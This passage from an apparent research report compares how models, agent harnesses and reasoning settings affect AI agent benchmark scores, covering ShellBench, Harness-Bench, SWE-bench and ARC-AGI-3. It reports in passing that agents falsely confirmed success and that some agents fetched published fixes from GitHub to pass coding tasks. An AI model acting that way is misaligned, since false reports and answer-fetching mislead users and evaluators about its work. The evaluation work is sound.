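The regression gives each model a single adjustment for all benchmarks. Opus is far ahead on one benchmark and far behind on another, so its adjustment averages out much of the difference. Wang's formula has no interaction terms, so the 5.3% and 0.7% figures leave out such differences, and IBM's 0.5% presumably does too.

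Software repair also leaves little room for models to differ. All five models tested on it in Claude Code passed between 81% and 100% of the time. Wang notes that these rates may be high partly because the models had seen the repairs in training.

IBM's order and Wang's can therefore both be correct for their own data. IBM's is the better guide to the average importance of each factor on these six benchmarks, because its grid is complete and its grades are official. Wang's regression would be more convincing if it gave the same order when restricted to the models on IBM's leaderboard, with interactions between model and benchmark included. But Wang's data has so many empty cells that the estimates might be too imprecise to establish an order.

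### Shortlisting and OpenAI Solo

Wang's results seem to directly contradict IBM's on two points. According to the Open Agent Leaderboard launch post, shortlisting improved performance for every model, but in Wang's regression it lowers success by 15 points. IBM's top configuration also uses OpenAI Solo, which ties for last place in the regression.

Wang suggests that shortlisting may remove tools the agent needs or send it to the wrong ones. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The only direct comparisons are on AppWorld, where success fell from 36% to 18% with DeepSeek V3.2 and from 16% to 9% with Gemini 3 Pro. Given the number of runs, each drop could be due to chance. The Gemini result is also compatible with that configuration's official average of 62%, because the configuration would need to average only about 73% on the other five benchmarks.

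Shortlisting did save tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 used about 93,000 tokens per model call without it and 11,000 with it, which suggests that tool descriptions made up most of the input. Wang estimates the cost per successful AppWorld task at $2.68 without shortlisting and $0.72 with it. A user who could check the results and retry failed tasks might prefer the cheaper version even if it does fail more often. The ReAct runs without shortlisting averaged nearly 18 model calls, so the long tool list didn't stop the agent from starting, at least in these traces.

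A simpler explanation for the conflict over OpenAI Solo is that the traces contain almost no evidence about the configuration IBM ranked first, OpenAI Solo with Opus. About 110 of the runs used OpenAI Solo, 67 of them with GPT-4.1. Opus was the model in nine AppWorld runs and at most four others.

OpenAI Solo does look bad with GPT-4.1. It came last on all three customer-service benchmarks, and its runs on the telecom tasks were very short. GPT-4.1 may quit tasks early in this harness, or the connection to the benchmark may end the conversation too soon, as happened with HAL's Generalist. Reading a few of the 17 telecom transcripts would probably show the cause.

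### How failed runs differ between kinds of work

Failed coding runs are long while failed customer-service runs are short, and this contrast doesn't depend on the regression. Research tasks follow the coding pattern, with failed BrowseComp+ runs using 2.3 times as many tokens as successful ones. The judge could be wrong about many individual runs without creating opposite patterns in the two kinds of work.

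The failures also differed by type of task. In customer service, nearly all were silent wrong answers, in which the agent confidently completes the wrong action and no error appears. Failed coding runs more often looped, never reached a solution or crashed. Braintrust's clustering tool, which groups similar traces without preset categories, sorted the problems it found into 11 classes. The largest was incomplete multi-step work, at 32.2%. False confirmation of success, the pattern in the Venmo errand, made up 10.9%.

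Other researchers have found the same pattern in coding. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that three agents' failed SWE-bench runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. Wang recommends capping the number of tokens a coding agent can use.

A cap on coding runs could do harm, however, because long runs may be a sign of hard tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found that every coding agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. It then compared agents on each of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. On 263 of these tasks (63%), the successful runs were longer.

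## What other experiments find about models and harnesses

Ewington-Pitsos and colleagues also found that the harness has an effect close to zero on average. In November 2026 they ran 12 models in five harnesses for ShellBench, and the harness's main effect explained 0.36% of the variance, compared with 0.5% in IBM's experiment. The model's main effect explained 95.7%, compared with IBM's 27.8%. Much of that difference probably comes from how the variance was calculated. They first averaged each configuration's results over all tasks, which removed differences in task difficulty. IBM's unexplained 71.7% probably still includes those differences.

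### The model's share depends on which models compete

ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Each comes with a folder of typically about 190 files, some of which are outdated or contradict each other. The harnesses were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi, all with their default tools. Nearly every configuration attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, which gave 53,100 runs.

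The harness averages ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw, while the model averages ranged from 18.8% for GPT-6 Luna to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But few buyers would be deciding between those two models, since Luna costs about one cent per run and Astra about $1.10. A buyer who wants the best results would compare Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the averages of these three are only 1.1 points apart.

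When Ewington-Pitsos and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the harness's rose to 16.5%. The published scores for the top three models alone give about 2% for the model, 55% for the harness and 43% for the interaction. The harness's share in the same experiment therefore ranges from 0.4% to 55%, depending on how many weaker models the analyst includes.

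Most of the 55% comes from Claude Code. Astra and Sol pass 62% to 65% of attempts in the other four harnesses, but only 55% and 53% in Claude Code. Fable, Anthropic's own model, reaches 63% there. Across all 12 models, Claude Code was the best harness for five and the worst for another five. These gains and losses largely cancel in its average, as they did for models A and B in the four-score example.

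It isn't clear why OpenAI's models do badly in Claude Code. They made about two and a half times as many tool calls there as they did on average, but that could be an effect of the problem rather than its cause. The cause is clearer for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which passed 56% of attempts in Pi and 38% in Claude Code. In Claude Code, 19% of its runs left no files to grade.

Some harness effects also depend on the grading criteria. In the restaurant task, the user wants a short note that recommends a place and names the files behind the decision. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, mainly because the notes didn't name the required files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw, a difference that would matter little to a user who only wanted the recommendation.

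Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the harness that finished first. Its lead over Pi was a hundredth of a point, and Codex moved from fourth to first when the researchers dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, so the order of the harnesses means little. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own runs. It agreed with human reviewers on 90% of 278 sampled decisions, but even a small bias towards its own work could affect the model ranking, because three models finished within 1.1 points of each other. Such a bias would affect the harness comparison less, because every harness ran the same models under the same judge.

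Reasoning effort affected some models' scores more than the harness did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 19 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while its scores in the five harnesses were within six points of each other. IBM hasn't published the effort settings for its runs, so different settings could account for part of the gaps between the models it tested.

### The same calculation for other grids

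*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) paired ten models with seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. A program checks the finished files and gives credit for each completed part. For nine of the models, scores differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

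The next table compares the variance shares in this experiment with those in ShellBench, IBM's test and MedicalHarness, Wang and colleagues' experiment with medical tasks. The shares for Harness-Bench and ShellBench's three leaders come from applying the method of the four-score example to the published scores. The last column uses the same conversion as the table of possible interactions for IBM's results.

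| Experiment | Model | Harness | Interaction | Spread between harnesses for every 10 points between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 27.8% | 0.5% | Unknown | 1.3 to 8.5 points |
| ShellBench, 11 models | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 2.1 points |
| ShellBench, best five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 6.4 points |
| ShellBench, best three | 2% | 55% | 43% | 14.8 points |
| Harness-Bench, ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% | 7.4 points |
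| Harness-Bench without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% | 5.7 points |
| MedicalHarness, five models | 58% | 12% | 12% | 4.2 to 8.0 points |

The model matters more than the harness in every row except the one with three nearly equal models. But in Harness-Bench, MedicalHarness and the smaller ShellBench comparisons, changing the harness moves scores at least 40% as much as changing the model. That is probably more than a reader would expect from the harness's shares alone, which are mostly 11% to 17%. The possible range for IBM's test is too wide to tell whether the harness matters as much there.

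A single model can also account for much of an interaction. Without Qwen, the interaction's share in Harness-Bench falls from 38% to 17%, while the harness's share stays at 11%. Both interaction shares include some luck, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. MedicalHarness repeated its runs, and the variation between them accounts for the 18% missing from its row.

Yao and colleagues also measured how much a company could gain by matching harnesses to models. They chose the best harness for each model on one part of the tasks and tested the choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged. The gain in this test was therefore small and mostly relevant to work where a nearly finished job is of no use, though a company that had planned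 to run Qwen in Goose would have gained far more.

### How much of a gap is luck

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured this variation in scientific work. Their agent has to find a specialist AI model and operate it correctly, for example to estimate how far galaxies' light has shifted towards red. They tried 432 settings of the agent on each of four tasks and ran every setting five times. About 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same setting, even after they excluded runs that made no genuine attempt.

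With one run per setting, luck would account for 54% of the spread in scores. If the rest reflects real differences between settings, averaging five runs would reduce luck's share to about a fifth. A researcher who ran each setting once and picked the highest score would often choose a setting that scored well by luck.

The 54% describes single runs of single tasks, so it doesn't apply to IBM's percentages. Luck partly cancels out when a score is averaged over many tasks. In MedicalHarness, where each score covers 23 to 32 tasks, repeated runs account for 18% of the variance. In ShellBench, each configuration's score is an average of 900 runs, and the published variation between attempts suggests that luck makes up about a tenth of the 4.0% interaction. IBM's averages over models and benchmarks are probably fairly stable too.

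Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of switching harnesses with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model in the same harness reversed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also reversed 13%, and switching models reversed 26%.

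Their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a team with only that run could have reported in good faith as a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

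Using more tasks also makes real differences easier to detect. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. A comparison of two harnesses with one model on IBM's airline benchmark has about as little statistical power as the 45-task comparison.

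They also had to block the agents' web access, because in early runs 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub. With web access, a harness with a good search tool could score highest by finding the published repair, and repeating the runs would only make its lead look more reliable.

### Information can matter more than the model

Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings: the information the agent gets, whether it reasons before acting, how firmly the prompt asks it to check its answer, how much time it has, and the size of its model. The information ranged from the task alone to the task plus the name of the right specialist model, instructions for loading it and a full recipe for the task. Information had the largest effect of the five settings on all three tasks where a specialist model was worth using.

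As expected, a recipe helped. The experiment used three versions of Qwen3.5, the largest with about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. On the task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, information had almost three times the effect of model size. More information also made the runs shorter and cheaper.

However, the order depends on the model family. With Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect. Step-3.7-Flash, an open-weight model from another developer, again benefited most from more information.

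None of this contradicts IBM's figures, because IBM's protocol gives every agent the same task and context. Information is a third factor, which the leaderboard holds fixed. A company that deploys an agent can give it better information at little cost by writing down how staff do a job, and this may improve results more than a new model or harness would.

Asking the agent to check its work made almost no difference. Even with the firmest instruction, about three quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer. In a separate test with two models, Wiedmann and colleagues added a tool that grades the agent's current answer against the correct one, and scores rose on every task. Few real jobs come with the correct answer, so this gain is an upper limit on what a checking tool can do. The results still suggest that developers who want an agent to check its work should build the check into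 the harness.

### What happens when a harness lacks a part

Some very large harness effects come from an incomplete connection between the agent and the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 350 software repairs. OpenClaw running GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks with a bare connection to the benchmark and 71.2% with a full one.

With the bare connection, the grader could not apply 69.1% of the submitted changes to the code. Among the changes it could apply, about 62% were correct, compared with about 72% with the full connection. Those two figures may cover tasks of different difficulty, but they suggest that most of the 52-point gap came from whether the agent submitted its changes in a usable form, rather than from how well it programmed.

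Even with full connections, seven harnesses ranged from 62.9% for GenericAgent to 73.1% for Hermes when they used GLM 5.1. With the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash, GenericAgent scored 38.5% and Hermes 62.8%. Without evidence that the grader failed to read some patches, this 24-point gap between finished harnesses is too large to attribute to that problem.

In tests of medical calculation and memory, Wang and colleagues found that the harness affected whether an agent gave an answer more than whether the answer was right. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, scores differed by only two to six points for eight of the ten combinations of model and test.

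*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports how many runs ended with output the grader could use in a test of 45 software repairs. With OpenCode and another harness, Pi CLI, the share was above 87% for every model. A run can finish without solving the task, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness finished every run and solved 89% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but its average success rate per attempt was 71%.

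Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one part at a time to find out which parts matter. One part summarises old turns when the conversation gets too long. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 points, because the history no longer fitted in the space the researchers allowed. Removing it made no clear difference on short calculations. A developer who tests only on short tasks could therefore remove a part that is necessary for long ones.

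Requiring the model to search for tools also caused trouble in Wang and colleagues' harness. The model had to search for a tool and then run it through a second command. Qwen often found the right tool but called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs and tripled the tokens used, with no change in the score. IBM found that shortlisting tools helps, but its filter lets the model call the listed tools directly, and the benefit may depend on that.

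### Older comparisons on coding tasks

Earlier tests of coding agents often found larger gaps between harnesses. The research group Epoch AI ran models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The company that serves the model can matter even more. Epoch AI compared 15 providers of the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on a set of difficult science questions. Some scored around 80% and others below 40%, partly because responses were cut off and settings were passed on incorrectly. If a study uses a different provider for each harness, readers may mistake a fault in the service for an effect of the harness.

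Public rankings show similar gaps on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) finds differences of 20 points or more between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6. Different teams submitted these entries and could tune their harnesses to the benchmark and choose when to submit, so the scores are weaker evidence of a harness's ordinary performance than results from a controlled test.

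The newer models that Liu and Han tested show much smaller differences in score between harnesses. On the set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were only 0.2 points apart, although Claude Code gives the model a long list of instructions and tools and mini-SWE-agent gives it a single tool. Newer models may need less help with this kind of work. But the benchmark and the versions of the harnesses also differ from those behind GPT-5's 16-point gap, so it's unclear how much of the change comes from the models.

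*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to compare models, harnesses and benchmarks together. The project made 21,730 runs with nine models and cost about $40,000. Most benchmarks were run with one harness made for that kind of task, and three were also run with the Generalist. With so few harnesses per benchmark, the results can't be split into shares as IBM's were.

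HAL's models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did worse with more reasoning effort in most runs. In ShellBench, which tested newer models, 11 of 12 did better at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. If the effect of reasoning effort can reverse between two generations of models, the effect of a harness might too.

### Harnesses built for unfamiliar games

The largest reported gain is on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules the agent has to work out. According to Inc. Russia, Nvidia's researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with their own harness. The harness has better memory management and a "supervisor" that redirects the agent when it gets stuck or retraces its steps. No model had scored above 30% without a special harness, so switching models would not have produced the same gain.

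This is a strong counterexample to the idea that harnesses hardly matter, but it's a second-hand account of one model on one benchmark. Inc. Russia doesn't give the number of runs or the cost. The supervisor may have helped partly by giving the agent more attempts and computing time, which a standard harness could also have used. A fair test would give both harnesses the same budget and use games that Nvidia's team had not seen while building theirs.

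Rodionov changed much less, adding a single instruction that encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A short script then resumed the conversation and reminded the agent of the goal, but gave no advice about the game. The average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across two models, each tested at two effort levels. The instruction changed only how the agent worked, as did the scripted restarts described earlier.

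The same instruction improved seven of eight results on a set of mazes, by at most about five points. Agents also used more tokens to achieve the gains on the games. On Terminal-Bench, some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly. So a change that helps an agent explore unfamiliar rules may do nothing for command-line work, where the model has probably learned useful procedures in training.

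Practice didn't reliably help either. Rodionov let the agent play seven tutorial mazes before the real one, and GPT-5.5 did worse in every set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol improved at one effort level and had mixed results at the other. Extra context can worsen a model's results if the model can't use it well.

A specialised harness can also outperform others because test data has leaked into it. Kapoor and colleagues excluded a harness made for the airline tasks of τ-bench after finding such a leak. Rodionov's specialised harness did not have this advantage, so its lead is better evidence that organisation itself can help.

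### Does the kind of comparison explain the disagreement?

One way to reconcile these results is to sort them by what the researchers changed. Swapping one finished, general-purpose harness for another should make little difference on average, while removing an essential part or adding one designed for the task should make a large difference. IBM's 0.5% fits this pattern because it comes from five general harnesses. The 52-point gap from OpenClaw's bare connection and Nvidia's result also fit.

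Finished harnesses can still score far apart, though, and a stripped-down one can match a finished one. Goose and OpenCode, both finished products, were 39 points apart with Qwen3.8-27B, and Muse Wonder Full's scores in Pi and Claude Code differed by 18 points. Mini-SWE-agent, which is about as stripped-down as a working harness can be, matched Claude Code on software repair. A missing part matters only if the model and the task need it.

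A specific fault in one pairing of model and harness better explains many of the large gaps. In Liu and Han's test, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen often reached the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, although a gain of that size could be luck.

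With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same harness scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks. An average over models would hide both results, even though a developer could probably fix the cause of the first with a few lines of code.

Faults like this don't explain everything. In ShellBench, only about 1% of Astra's and Sol's runs in Claude Code ended without files, yet both models scored seven to eight points below their averages there. Models may work better in a harness that resembles the one they trained in. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

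Experiments differ on whether the harness matters less for stronger models. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. In ShellBench, however, the typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was 9.9 points among the five strongest models and 6.2 points among all eleven. Part of the reason is that a model that passes 19% of attempts has little room to fall, but the harness still affected the strongest models' scores.

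The harness's effect on cost also depends on the model, but costs can differ widely even when success rates are similar. In ShellBench, Pi and OpenClaw both passed 45.2% of attempts, but Pi cost an average of $0.29 per run and OpenClaw $0.53. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive harness was under 10%. A company would therefore need to test costs with its own model too, but this would take far fewer runs than detecting a five-point difference in success.
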